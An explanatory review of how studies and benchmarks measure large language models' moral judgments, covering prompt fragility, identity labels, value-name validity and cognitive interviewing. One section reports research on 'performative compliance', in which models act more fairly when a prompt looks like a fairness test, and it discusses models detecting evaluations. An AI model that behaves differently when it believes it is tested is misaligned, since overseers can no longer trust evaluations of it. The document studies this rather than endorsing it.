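Suppose a researcher changes "a man" to "an executive" and 5% of a model's answers change. To know whether the label caused this, she needs to know how many answers change when she alters nothing, or only something that doesn't matter. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured this in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models assigned blame by choosing among five verdicts.

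Asking the models the same question three times produced differing verdicts in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range. Retelling the story from another point of view without changing the conflict altered 24.3%. The way of asking had an even larger effect. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same across three versions that varied whether the model explained itself before or after its verdict, where the instructions appeared and whether there were any instructions.

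Irrelevant material can also push answers in one direction. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short anecdotes, such as a story about a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions. When one action was clearly better, unpleasant anecdotes made one small Llama model over 30 percentage points less likely to choose it. The effects on GPT-4.1 were often too small to distinguish from zero.

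The 30-point drop is measured against a prompt with no anecdote. Neutral anecdotes also lowered the small model's score, and unpleasant ones lowered it by only a little over 10 points more. Much of the drop therefore came from adding any text. A study that compares "a man" with "a man who has spent thirty years running a large company" has the same problem, because the second description is longer and also implies higher status. A better comparison would replace "a man" with an equally long description of a man with an ordinary career.

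Facts that ought to matter often have effects no larger than these. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Sauter and Schirmer rewrote dilemmas so that breaking a moral rule would, for example, save the respondent's family instead of strangers. Most shifts across 22 models were between 5 and 15 points. In a small survey, people shifted by 12 points when the victims were family, 11 when the suffering was described vividly, and 8 when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect. The researchers averaged each model's answers over three ways of asking, both orders of the options and ten repetitions, which makes shifts of this size much easier to trust.

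A label effect doesn't have to exceed 7.5% or 24.3% to be real, because those figures count changes in every direction. Suppose a trivial edit makes a model switch to sparing the executive in 4 of 100 scenarios and away from sparing him in another 4. The answers change in 8% of scenarios, but the share in which he survives stays the same. If a label produces 8 switches towards sparing him and 3 away, the net shift of 5 points could be meaningful if it persists across many scenarios and several wordings.

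### Identity stated, worked out or left out

A model may treat a patient differently because she is Hispanic, or because the phrase "Hispanic woman" makes the prompt resemble the fairness tests used in its training. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Moral Safety in LLMs*. They adapted 100 everyday dilemmas, each involving someone in a described role, such as a teacher who must decide whether to report a friend who bullies students.

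The researchers used three versions of each dilemma. The neutral version omits gender and race. The direct version lists four people, A to D, and states the gender and race of each. The puzzle version gives clues, such as "If C is a man then A is Hispanic", which together have exactly one solution. The researchers then ask the model what should be done if, for example, person A is in the described role. A model that responds only to the facts should give the same answer in the direct and puzzle versions, because A is the same person in both.

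Three annotators marked which option was better for the person in the role, and they agreed almost perfectly. The "against" rate is calculated over dilemmas in which the model chose the better option for that person in the neutral version, and is the share in which it switches to the worse one once it has information about identity. The "in favour" rate is the share of the remaining dilemmas, in which the model first chose the worse option, where it switches to the better one.

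Fourteen models took the test, but the main results exclude one that refused to answer most of the direct questions. Replacing the stated identities with the hardest puzzles raised the against rate by 4.4 percentage points on average and the in-favour rate by only 0.9.

| Group | Against rate, identity stated | Against rate, hard puzzle | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.3% | 14.7% | 4.4 |
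| Women | 11.2% | 15.1% | 3.9 |
| Non-binary people | 9.4% | 14.3% | 4.9 |
| Asian | 10.9% | 15.2% | 4.3 |
| Black | 10.5% | 13.8% | 3.3 |
| Hispanic | 11.7% | 17.4% | 5.7 |
| Muslim | 8.1% | 12.4% | 4.3 |
| White | 10.1% | 14.6% | 4.5 |

Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning that models behave fairly when a prompt looks like a fairness test and less fairly when it does not. Failure to solve the puzzles can't explain the shift. When asked to list everyone's gender and race, every model in the main results answered completely and correctly at least 91% of the time, and almost all the other answers were unreadable rather than wrong. The models could therefore work out each person's gender and race, but they may not have done so when they only had to name an option.

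Other explanations are harder to exclude. One is that the effort of solving a puzzle caused the shift. To test this, the researchers gave six models puzzles of the same form about favourite numbers and letters, and conveyed gender and race through first names such as Jamal or Mei. In three small models, these puzzles reproduced between 85% and 100% of the original shift, so solving any puzzle seems to have been enough. They reproduced only 19% of it in DeepSeek V3.2 and 33% in Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers conclude that in these two larger models most of the shift came from hiding the identity. But the control puzzles also leave out the explicit description, so the results support this conclusion only if a model treats a name as it would an explicit statement of race.

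The pattern across groups also fits poorly with hidden prejudice. If training had taught models to protect minorities only when someone names them, the puzzle should have raised the against rate most for those groups. Instead, the rate rose by 4.5 points for white people and 3.3 for black people. It rose for women in 11 of the 13 models (p = 0.022), but that result is not significant after a standard correction for testing eight groups.

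A decision against the person in the role can be fair. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, that person is behaving badly, and the right action is not the one that benefits them. For example, reporting the bullying teacher counts as a decision against him. The rate also covers only the dilemmas in which the model first chose what was best for the person, about a third of the total, so a rise of 4.4 points is about 1.5 extra switches per 100 decisions.

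Wording had much larger effects. On a subset of 20 dilemmas, the researchers rephrased the question about person A in three ways. Gemma 2's net result, in favour minus against, was −29.7 points with "Suppose for a moment" and +13.4 with "If individual X turns out to be". The against rate was higher than the in-favour rate in 16 of 18 combinations of model and wording, so the general tilt seems robust. The extra tilt from hiding the identity is less certain, and in three models, including GPT-4o, it went the other way. The experiment is still a good way to test whether a model responds to a word or to the fact behind it, but so far the difference is small on average and varies from model to model.

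### The same verdict, different motives

Models can also agree with people about a case while describing it quite differently. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of people (125 and 742) rated the doctor's moral character and motives from 1 to 6.

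The models' average character ratings followed people's closely across the four versions, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.95 in the comparison with the first sample. The ratings of motives matched much less closely. The table shows how much each rating changed in that comparison when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

| Rating | People | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
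| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People rated the doctor's character higher when he reported the fraud, but they did not think he was more eager to help others, and they were more likely to suspect that he wanted to hurt a colleague. Every model treated the report as a sign of kindness. Researchers who recorded only the character ratings would have concluded that the models' judgments of him were much like people's.

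The kidney interviews revealed this problem when participants agreed about a patient for different reasons. It would show up in a new case that separated the motives, such as one where the doctor's emails proved that he reported the fraud out of spite. People who suspected hostility rated his character lower, but this relationship was weaker in four of the five models. Those models might therefore react less to the emails, though Wu and Dreher didn't test this.

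The high correlations are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, because each is based on only four averages. Llama 3.1 had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the doctor's character almost the same whether he stayed silent (4.09) or went to a newspaper (4.08). Differences in how models use the scale could explain some of the weaker relationships, since many of their ratings were at or near the maximum. But they can't explain why every model rated the doctor as more helpful when he reported the fraud, while people did not.

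### Lives in different countries

One well-known result depends on nationality, a label with many associations. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, had models choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to give each outcome a score. The researchers used these scores to calculate exchange rates between lives, and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

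The number seems to measure how much the model values each nationality, but a country's name also suggests how old and rich its people are, how good their hospitals are and whether anyone else would help them. Someone might favour victims from a poor country over those from a rich one because she assumes that they are younger or have no other hope of treatment. These inferences need not all favour the same country. Japan's population is older than America's, so a concern for years of life would favour the Americans. To find out how much nationality itself matters, researchers would have to state the victims' ages, wealth and prospects, and check that the model took these facts into account.

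The calculation can also turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. The researchers assumed that an outcome's score rises with the logarithm of the number of lives. Suppose that saving ten times as many people raises the score by only 0.3, and that naming one country instead of another also raises it by 0.3. The exchange rate is then ten to one. If saving ten times as many people raised the score by 1 instead, the same effect of nationality would give a rate of only about two to one. A large exchange rate may therefore mean that the number of people has little effect on the model's scores.

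Choosing between two outcomes also gives respondents no way to say that the lives are equal. Bigman and Gray showed that offering this option can change people's answers considerably.

### What models say a label means

None of these studies asked models how they interpreted "executive" or "large man". Shafiei and colleagues checked whether models could identify a person's gender and race, but not what else the models inferred from those traits. Wu and Dreher came closer by asking about motives, though a model's description of a motive may not show what led to its verdict.

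Takemoto asked PaLM 2 to explain some of its choices in the car scenarios where it had saved the less fit of two equally large groups. It often answered that its choice would result in fewer deaths, which was impossible. It gave the same reason in other cases where it had saved the smaller group. Either PaLM 2 had misread the scenarios or its explanations were unrelated to its choices. In both cases, its fitness score is weak evidence of how it values fitness.

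Fitness would be a good attribute to ask newer models about. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that GPT-4, the Gemini models and several Claude models favoured the less fit characters, whereas people favoured the fitter ones. The models may interpret "large" as strong, or training may have made them avoid answers that seem to disparage fat people. This would be easier to test with models than with people, because researchers could show the same model each version of a scenario in a separate conversation, with no memory of the other, and compare what it infers from "a man" and from "a large man".

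Models may also answer differently because they detect that they are being tested. Shafiei and colleagues suggest this explanation for their results and cite research on models' ability to detect evaluations, but they did not measure whether the models they tested did so. A logic puzzle about the race and gender of four strangers is an unusual request, and could look more like a test than a plain list does.

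The Moral Machine is especially easy to recognise because its scenarios and results have been widely discussed since 2018. A large model may have learned from its training text that people prefer to spare the young, and could repeat that finding without weighing the lives in the scenario. Its answers would then be closer to the human figures, which could contribute to the trend in the 2026 study. Researchers could test for this by comparing a model's answers to the original scenarios with its answers to new ones that pose the same choices in an unfamiliar setting, such as a flooded mine with one working lift.

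## Do the value names in benchmarks fit the choices they are attached to?

The ambiguous labels discussed so far describe people and outcomes. A dilemma benchmark, a set of moral choices used to describe or score a language model's values, also labels the answers. Its designers decide that choosing A shows "honesty" and choosing B shows "loyalty", then add up a model's choices to see which values it prefers. The model doesn't have to be shown these value names. Even if it interprets every scenario correctly, its honesty score can be misleading, because it may have chosen A for a reason unrelated to honesty.

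### How a disliked dish becomes a value score

For *DailyDilemmas* (2024), Chiu, Jiang and Choi had GPT-4 write everyday dilemmas and name the values at stake. GPT-4 turned short descriptions of actions, such as eating food you don't like, into three-sentence dilemmas. In this example, you are a guest at the house of a friend who has put a lot of effort into a dish you dislike, and you must either force yourself to eat it or admit that you don't like it. GPT-4 then wrote a short story about what might go wrong after each choice. If you eat the dish, you get food poisoning and your friend feels guilty. If you refuse, your friend is hurt.

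Finally, GPT-4 listed everyone affected, the values that applied to each of them and a reason for each value. The researchers generated over 50,000 dilemmas and dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 names. The benchmark uses 1,360 of the dilemmas, 80 from each of 17 topics. Many of the names overlap. "Autonomy", "freedom", "personal freedom" and "freedom of choice" are separate values, and so are "dependence" and "dependency".

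A value's score is the number of times a model chose the action it was attached to, minus the number of times the model chose the other action. To compare models, Chiu and colleagues grouped the value names into broader categories and divided each score by the category's total. GPT-4-turbo scored 9.4% on truthfulness and Mixtral scored −9.7%. If GPT-4-turbo answered every dilemma, its score means it chose the side labelled truthful about 55% of the time.

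The table shows how the scores change when a model chooses to eat the dish. The third column uses GPT-4's value names, before the rare ones are dropped. The last column uses value names that another reader might reasonably prefer.

| Value name | GPT-4's reason for it | GPT-4's naming | Another reader's naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for others' effort | You acknowledge your friend's work | +1 | +1 |
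| Self-sacrifice | You put your discomfort aside | +1 | +1 |
| Care | Your friend cooked for you | +1 | 0 |
| Effort | Your friend spent time cooking | 0 | 0 |
| Observance | Other guests see what you do | +1 | 0 |
| Professionalism | Health workers must treat you if you fall ill | +1 | 0 |
| Responsibility | The same | +1 | 0 |
| Honesty | Refusing would express your true feelings | −1 | −1 |
| Authenticity | Refusing would be true to your tastes | −1 | −1 |
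| Vulnerability | Your friend risked criticism by cooking | −1 | 0 |
| Conformity | Not on GPT-4's list | none | +1 |

The friend cooked the meal whether or not the guest eats it. GPT-4's labels reflect this for "effort", which it attached to both actions so that it cancels out, but it attached "care" only to eating. The second reader treats "care" the same way as "effort", ignores the doctors, and adds "conformity" because the guest avoids an awkward scene. A third reader might think that telling a friend the truth is caring, and attach "care" to refusing. The same decision to eat would then add 1 to the model's care score, leave it unchanged or subtract 1, depending on who named the values.

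A stricter naming rule would remove the doctors. In *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026), a language model labels each option with the single core value behind it, in one to four words, based on the option's benefits and drawbacks. Under this rule, the dish dilemma might become "care" against "honesty", which is how Chiu and colleagues summarise it. These labels are simpler, but a guest who eats the dish out of embarrassment would still be scored as choosing care.

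### One vague name can decide a result

Naming errors might cancel out over many dilemmas, but they won't if the result depends mostly on one name. Chiu and colleagues tested whether Claude 3 Haiku followed a principle published by its developer, Anthropic, that a response should be less risky for the survival of humanity. GPT-4-turbo classified values as supporting or opposing the principle, and each value's weight was based on how often GPT-4-turbo classified it the same way in ten attempts. In dilemmas where the two sides conflicted, the supporting values scored 34.1 and the opposing values, mostly kinds of freedom, scored 16.2. The researchers concluded that the model put safety ahead of freedom, in line with the principle.

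However, "responsibility" alone contributed 27 of the 34.1 points. Without it, the supporting values score 7.1 and the conclusion reverses. GPT-4 also used "responsibility" for the doctors' duty to treat food poisoning, so the label is not a reliable sign of concern about human extinction.

Another finding is that GPT-4-turbo prefers disclosing information to protecting privacy, even though its developer, OpenAI, has a principle about protecting privacy. The weighted scores were 7.5 for disclosure and 6.0 for privacy. Six of the 7.5 points came from "transparency", which was selected six times. If two of those six choices had instead been labelled "honesty", which was not on the list for this principle, privacy would have scored higher.

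To compare their material with real life, Chiu and colleagues matched each of 30 posts from a Reddit forum about personal conflicts with the three most similar dilemmas, and judged about half of the pairs to be similar. Agreement on these judgements, corrected for chance, was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53). For five posts, they also found that about 60% of the value names, or related words, appeared in readers' comments. This suggests that GPT-4 named values that people talk about in such situations, but not that it attached them to the right actions, for which the paper reports no agreement figure.

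### Asking people instead of a model

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked people about broken rules rather than values. Their survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better and 680 in which neither is. It uses ten of Bernard Gert's moral rules, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". Three annotators answered concrete questions about each action, such as whether it directly results in a death, and the majority answer became the label. All three agreed on 83% of labels in the clear scenarios and 70% in the ambiguous ones.

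These figures are hard to interpret because they aren't corrected for chance. Most actions break few of the ten rules, so annotators can often agree just by answering no. If each annotator said yes at random one time in ten, all three would agree 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 73% of the time. To tell how good 70% is, we would need to know how often they said yes and whether agreement was counted rule by rule.

People should nevertheless find it easier to say whether an action deceives someone than which value it expresses. The main results of MoralChoice don't depend on the labels, because they concern which action each model chose and how consistently. The labels become a problem only when someone uses them to explain a choice. In one scenario, a basketball player can fake a foul to win a free throw, and at least 7 of the 28 models strongly preferred faking it. Scherrer and colleagues note that models often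 chose the worse action in scenarios about sports and games, where that action typically broke the rule against cheating or deceiving. The models that preferred faking the foul may have given little weight to the rule against cheating, or may have treated faking a foul as an accepted part of the game.

Sometimes a value name applies to both options. *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework* (2024) builds each scenario around a moral word and reports that, in some, both actions could be seen as going against it. It labels whichever action opposes the word more directly and strongly as the violation. A model that chose the other action in such a case was recorded as upholding the value, though it may only have violated it less.

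*D2VBench* (Hao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) started with the values. Experts drew up 158 value concepts, and language models then wrote 10,000 Chinese-language scenarios to fit them. Two annotators passed or failed each scenario according to whether the values at stake were clear and the situation was close to daily life. They later checked in the same way whether the four possible actions were reasonable and relevant. Experts settled any disagreements. Before starting, annotators had to reach a kappa of at least 0.75 with the experts' answers on 50 practice items. That is a demanding entry test, but the paper's account of the annotation doesn't give the two annotators' agreement rate on the finished items.

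In one scenario, listed under "environmental safety", a pesticide dealer's products have poisoned a river. But villagers have also fallen ill, the government is about to ban the products, the dealer's father calls any change a betrayal of the family, and competitors threaten a boycott. Hao and colleagues added several of these pressures to make the conflict more realistic. The added pressures also make it harder to tell what an answer shows, since a dealer who switches to safer products may only want to keep his licence.

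The scoring makes the value name even less informative. A model writes a free answer, and two other models match it to one or more of the four actions and count how many prepared arguments it covers, out of about 13 for each action. The action that best fits "universal values" counts 1.5 times as much as the others, but by the printed formula this weight cancels out if the answer matches only one action. An answer that matches only the best action and covers 7 of its 13 arguments therefore scores 54, while one that matches only a worse action and covers 10 of 13 scores 77. Hao and colleagues say that higher scores reflect more complete coverage as well as better positions. A high score on the environmental scenarios thus shows that a model argues thoroughly about environmental problems, whether or not the model gives the environment much weight.

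Models could also name their own reasons, but those names are less stable than the choices. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) asked five models to give a verdict on 100 scenarios and name the ethical framework they had used, such as utilitarian or deontological. Letting the models reason before answering changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the framework in 9% to 19%. Some of this gap is expected, because there were six possible frameworks and only two verdicts. Frameworks also varied more than verdicts when Madur repeated the same request.

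### Rarely chosen, usually accepted

A model can seem to hold or lack a value depending on how many options it is given. In *From Stability to Inconsistency*, Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025) used moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgements to six basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity (preserving purity and sacred things). GPT-4o wrote 1,079 dilemmas, each with six actions, one for each concern. The researchers then gave models either a single action to accept or reject, or a choice among two, three or all six.

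The table gives GPT-4o's results for two foundations. For each foundation, the figures for two and three options are averages over all combinations that included that foundation.

| Actions offered | Chose or accepted "sanctity" | Chose or accepted "fairness" | Share if all were equally popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 83% | 68% | – |
| Two | 44% | 59% | 50% |
| Three | 30% | 39% | 33% |
| Six | 7% | 33% | 17% |

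A researcher would conclude from the first row that GPT-4o cares more about sanctity than fairness, and from the last that it hardly cares about sanctity at all. Jotautaitė and colleagues interpret such results as inconsistency, but one question is whether an action is acceptable and the other is which action is best. A consistent model would produce the same pattern if the sanctity action were usually acceptable but seldom the best available, while the fairness action were sometimes the best and sometimes unacceptable.

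Acceptance also depends on how readily a model accepts actions in general. GPT-4 accepted 84% of all the actions it was offered, and Claude 3 accepted 39%. The gap between them on the sanctity action, which GPT-4 accepted in 91% of dilemmas and Claude 3 in 37%, is therefore not specific to sanctity.

The name "sanctity" is doubtful in the example the researchers print. A manager at a software company discovers a security flaw that could expose customers' data. In the "sanctity" option, the manager stops all other projects and concentrates on "cleansing the software" until it meets the highest security standards. Most people would call that thoroughness, so a model that accepts the option has shown little about its attitude to purity or the sacred. Nor does a model reject those values by preferring to warn customers.

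Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to write equally convincing options for every foundation. By their count, care appears in 1,068 scenarios and sanctity in only 803. So models may rarely choose sanctity because many of its options are weak. GPT-4o graded its own dilemmas on 20 questions. One of the researchers graded a tenth of the dilemmas by hand and agreed with GPT-4o over 92% of the time. But some questions were as simple as whether the text was in the first person, so that figure doesn't measure how often they agreed that an option expressed sanctity.

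### Steady scores under the wrong name

Designers can also test whether a benchmark gives stable results, but few do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of language models. Five used new questions written to fit a theory, five used questionnaires designed for people, and four drew on established tests or surveys. Only three came with statistics on whether their measurements could be repeated.

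Didenko and colleagues propose checking whether models keep the same rank order when the topic, the role assigned to the model, the language or the randomness setting changes. They tested twenty models on scenarios with two legitimate options and found that the order held, even though scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. For example, three models might choose the "secular" option 40%, 50% and 60% of the time in questions about work, and 60%, 70% and 80% of the time in questions about family. The ranking is the same, but the first model looks traditional on work and secular on family. The researchers therefore advise against interpreting a score without knowing which topics produced it.

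A stable ranking is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that "secular" is the right name for the difference between them. If the secular options also happened to be more cautious, the ranking could be just as stable but measure caution instead.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet show that a model can become more consistent without judging any better. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas, rewarding the arguments the model itself judged stronger. On the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the share of verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. They then looked at three other measures.

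| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Took the narrator's side whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Showing the untrained model four worked examples made its verdicts even steadier, with only 2.1% changing, but it then accepted the user's framing 29% of the time. The study covers a single small model, and the changes after training in the last two rows are modest. It doesn't test value names either, but it does show that a researcher can't infer good judgement from steady answers.

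*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of construct validity in language model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, describes what other evidence is needed. A test has face validity if it looks right at first sight, and most value names would pass. Content validity requires the tasks to cover every important aspect of the concept. As with Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test, the scores should also correlate with tests of similar things (convergent validity) and not with tests of different things (discriminant validity).

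Both kinds of correlation are likely to be a problem for value names. A model's truthfulness score in DailyDilemmas should rise with its integrity score in D2VBench, but the first counts choices and the second counts arguments. Distinguishing one value from another is even harder when several are attached to the same action. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a DailyDilemmas case in which Emma must decide whether to make her health status public. A model that says she should gets one point each for honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love. If these names usually appear together, their scores will rise and fall together, even if the model responds to only one of them.

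### Can a poor name still predict behaviour?

Benchmark designers could reply that a score can be useful, whatever it is called, if it predicts behaviour outside the test. Cronbach and Meehl made the same allowance for a tester who only wants to predict sweating. A hospital that wants a chatbot to keep patients' records confidential could rely on a "privacy" score if models with high scores guarded records better, even if they did so out of general caution.

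The tests that Didenko and colleagues cite are discouraging. In one, Kovač and colleagues found a correlation below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task, so the values accounted for less than 9% of the variation in behaviour. In another, Shen and colleagues compared the weight a model gave a value with its own ratings of the corresponding actions, and found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3, with some negative. A third comes from STONIC, a benchmark that takes its scenarios from DailyDilemmas, MoralChoice and two other collections. A model's ranking of values on a standard questionnaire was almost unrelated to the ranking from its written responses to situations, with a median correlation of 0.04 across 14 comparisons. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of such tests, also cites work that found a systematic gap between the moral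 principles models state and the judgements they make.

Most of this evidence concerns values that models stated in questionnaires, which is a point in favour of dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues chose scenarios over questionnaires partly because questionnaire answers may not reflect what a model would prefer in a specific situation. Choosing in a dilemma is at least closer to behaviour than agreeing with a general statement, so dilemma scores may predict behaviour better.

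One experiment with DailyDilemmas gives some reason to doubt that the value names fit. Chiu and colleagues instructed GPT-4-turbo to favour privacy in one version and openness in another. Both versions moved its score towards privacy. The researchers concluded that users can't steer the model's values this way. But the score changed, so the model did not ignore the instructions, and an instruction to be open should not make a model more protective of privacy. Perhaps the instructions worked, but the value names did not describe what changed. The comparison rests on so few dilemmas that the result could also be chance.

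## How can researchers find and correct misread labels?

The easiest way to find out how people read a label is to ask a few of them before the experiment starts. Survey agencies do this with cognitive interviews, in which people answer draft questions and explain how they understood them. An interviewer may ask a participant to think aloud while answering, to put the question in her own words, or to answer a follow-up question, called a probe, such as "What does that term mean to you?"

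*Cognitive Interviewing*, a guide for international surveys by Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, recommends at least two rounds of interviews so that researchers can test their rewordings. It cites a norm of 5 to 15 interviews per round, which is enough to find common readings but not rare ones. If one person in ten reads a label a certain way, ten interviews have a 65% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one in fifty does, the chance is 18%.

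### A protocol for "criminal"

The Moral Machine's characters included a criminal, and the site never explained what he had done. Suppose the designers of a new experiment want to use the same word, and write down beforehand that it means anyone with a criminal conviction and stands for low social standing. They tell each participant that a self-driving car's brakes have failed and that it will kill either a man or a criminal. An interviewer could then work through these steps:

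1. Ask the participant to choose, and to say everything that goes through her mind while she does.
2. Ask her to describe the situation in her own words.
3. Ask: "What kind of person did you picture when you read 'criminal'?"
4. Ask: "What did you think would happen after the crash?"
5. Ask: "Was there anything in the story you found hard to believe?"
6. Ask: "Suppose you knew that he would never commit another crime. Would you choose differently?"

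The fourth question is there because people use social knowledge, as well as the meanings of the words, to understand a story. *Hidden Assumptions*, a US Census Bureau paper on vignettes, describes this social knowledge as expectations about what happens and what should happen. The last question has to come after the others because it could introduce the idea of future crimes to the participant.

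None of the questions is about why she chose as she did. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong cite research suggesting that people have little access to the basis of their attitudes, so answers to "why" questions can be unreliable. People should find it easier to report what they pictured a moment ago.

A coder then compares each answer with the intended reading. The answers below are invented.

| Answer | Code |
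|---|---|
| "Someone who's been convicted of something. It doesn't say what." | Intended reading |
| "A man in a mask running out of a bank." | Different sense: a crime in progress |
| "He'd only go and hurt somebody else." | Added inference: future danger |
| "The car can't know he's a criminal." | Stipulation not believed |
| "He broke the law, so he should bear the risk." | Intended reading, unexpected reason: desert |

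One participant may need several codes. *Design and Analysis of Cognitive Interviews for Comparative Multinational Testing* (Miller, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2011) describes three levels of analysis, which were used for 135 interviews in seven countries. The researcher works out what each participant meant, looks for patterns across the interviews, and checks whether the patterns differ between groups. For "criminal", the last step might show that participants in one country picture pickpockets and those in another picture gangsters. The designers would then need to specify the crime before comparing the two countries' results.

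### How far to trust what people report

Two people who listen to the same interview often disagree about whether it reveals a problem. In *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews*, Conrad and Blair had eight interviewers each conduct five interviews about a 49-item questionnaire, and four coders listened to all 40 recordings. Chance-corrected agreement between interviewers and coders on whether an answer showed any problem was only 0.31. At least one coder found a problem 0.42 times per question, but all four found the same problem only 0.004 times per question, or about once in 250 questions.

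Half of the interviewers were experienced and worked as they normally did. The others were less experienced and could probe only when a participant showed some sign of difficulty, such as a long pause. Agreement was higher for the restricted interviews (0.38) than for the ordinary ones (0.24). This may be partly because over a third of the experienced interviewers' probes asked what a term meant when it had caused no visible trouble. If the participant then gives a vague definition, a listener can't tell whether she misread the term or just finds it hard to define.

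This restriction wouldn't suit moral dilemmas, because someone who pictures a bank robber has no reason to pause. Researchers have to probe people who show no difficulty, and the wording of the probe matters a great deal. Conrad, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording in 67 interviews about a health survey, reported in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence*. One survey question was about how important it is that people are judged by their own actions rather than their relatives'. Some participants were then asked a leading probe, whether they had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers, while others were asked an open one, whom they had pictured doing the judging. For the leading probes, the researchers deliberately chose readings that few people would come up with on their own.

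With leading probes, participants accepted the suggested reading as their only one 39% of the time on average. With open probes, they volunteered it as their only reading 10% of the time. Including people who also mentioned another reading narrows the gap to 45% against 23%. Some of the remaining difference may arise because recognising a reading is easier than describing one, but much of it is probably agreement with the interviewer. Participants without a bachelor's degree accepted 53% of the suggested readings, compared with 31% for graduates, but the two groups hardly differed with open probes.

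An interviewer who asks "Did you picture someone violent?" will hear "yes" too often. Conrad and Blair cite evidence that thinking aloud can make people better or worse at the task they are describing. It could make a participant weigh a dilemma more carefully than she would on a website, so researchers shouldn't pool choices made in interviews with those from the main experiment.

### Counting the readings

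Interviews can reveal how someone reads a label but not how common that reading is. To measure that, researchers can put the same probes to hundreds of people in an online survey. Lenzner and Neuert (2017), in *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing*, compared 20 interviews with 508 online questionnaires on four questions about citizenship. The two methods found almost the same problems and led to the same rewordings.

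One question asked how important it is that citizens may engage in "civil disobedience". The phrase suggested violence to 15% of the people in interviews and 12% of those online. If both had been random samples, the interview result would be compatible with a true share from 3% to 38%, and the online result with one from roughly 9% to 15%. People who thought of violence also rated the right as less important, so the misreading biased answers toward lower importance. Lenzner and Neuert proposed replacing the phrase with "nonviolent protest".

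Online probing loses some information. About 14% of the online answers were blank, unintelligible, too short or copied from the web, and nobody could ask the respondent to say more. Interviews and online probing also gave different estimates of how many people found "civil disobedience" unfamiliar (30% in interviews, 5% online), perhaps because people talking to an interviewer comment on a word before they try to explain it.

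A larger study of the same phrase shows how probes can help explain a difference between countries. In an international survey, people in Canada, Denmark and the United States had rated the right to civil disobedience at about 4 out of 7, while people in Germany, Hungary and Spain had rated it at 5.0 to 5.5. Behr, Braun and colleagues (2014), in *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, repeated the question online with 3,695 people in the same six countries. They asked some respondents what they associated with the phrase and others why they had chosen their rating.

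Americans and Canadians mentioned violence or destruction much more often than the others, which supports the suspicion that they read the phrase differently. But between 12% and 18% of the Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards explained their rating by complaining that politicians ignore the public, compared with 4% to 7% elsewhere. Country alone accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings, but only about 6% once the analysis included people's stated reasons. Some of the gap between countries was therefore real disagreement about politics, which better wording should not remove. The stated reasons are limited evidence, since more than a quarter of respondents gave no usable one and others may have thought of theirs only when asked.

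The two methods work best in sequence. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong describe a team at the US National Center for Health Statistics that interviewed people to learn how they read its questions, then turned those readings into multiple-choice probes for a web survey. Multiple-choice answers are quicker to analyse, but the experiment with leading probes suggests that researchers should offer several readings at once, plus a "something else" option.

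Group discussions are a poor substitute for either method. In *The Performance of Vignettes in Focus Groups and Cognitive Interviews*, Meyers, Trejo and Lykke (2017) report a US Census Bureau test in seven languages. Participants read about Mrs Smith, who pays nothing to live with her son while he pays the mortgage, and decided how she should answer a question about her home. The correct answer was "owned with a mortgage".

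| Language | Correct in individual interviews | Correct in focus groups |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 61% | 67% |
| Spanish | 20% | 67% |
| Arabic | 53% | 86% |
| English | 93% | 79% |

The Spanish figure for interviews represents two people out of ten, so its exact size means little. But several Spanish speakers said in the interviews that they were unfamiliar with mortgages, a problem that seldom came up in the groups. Some group participants changed their answers after more confident members spoke. A researcher who had run only groups would have thought the question worked fairly well in Spanish.

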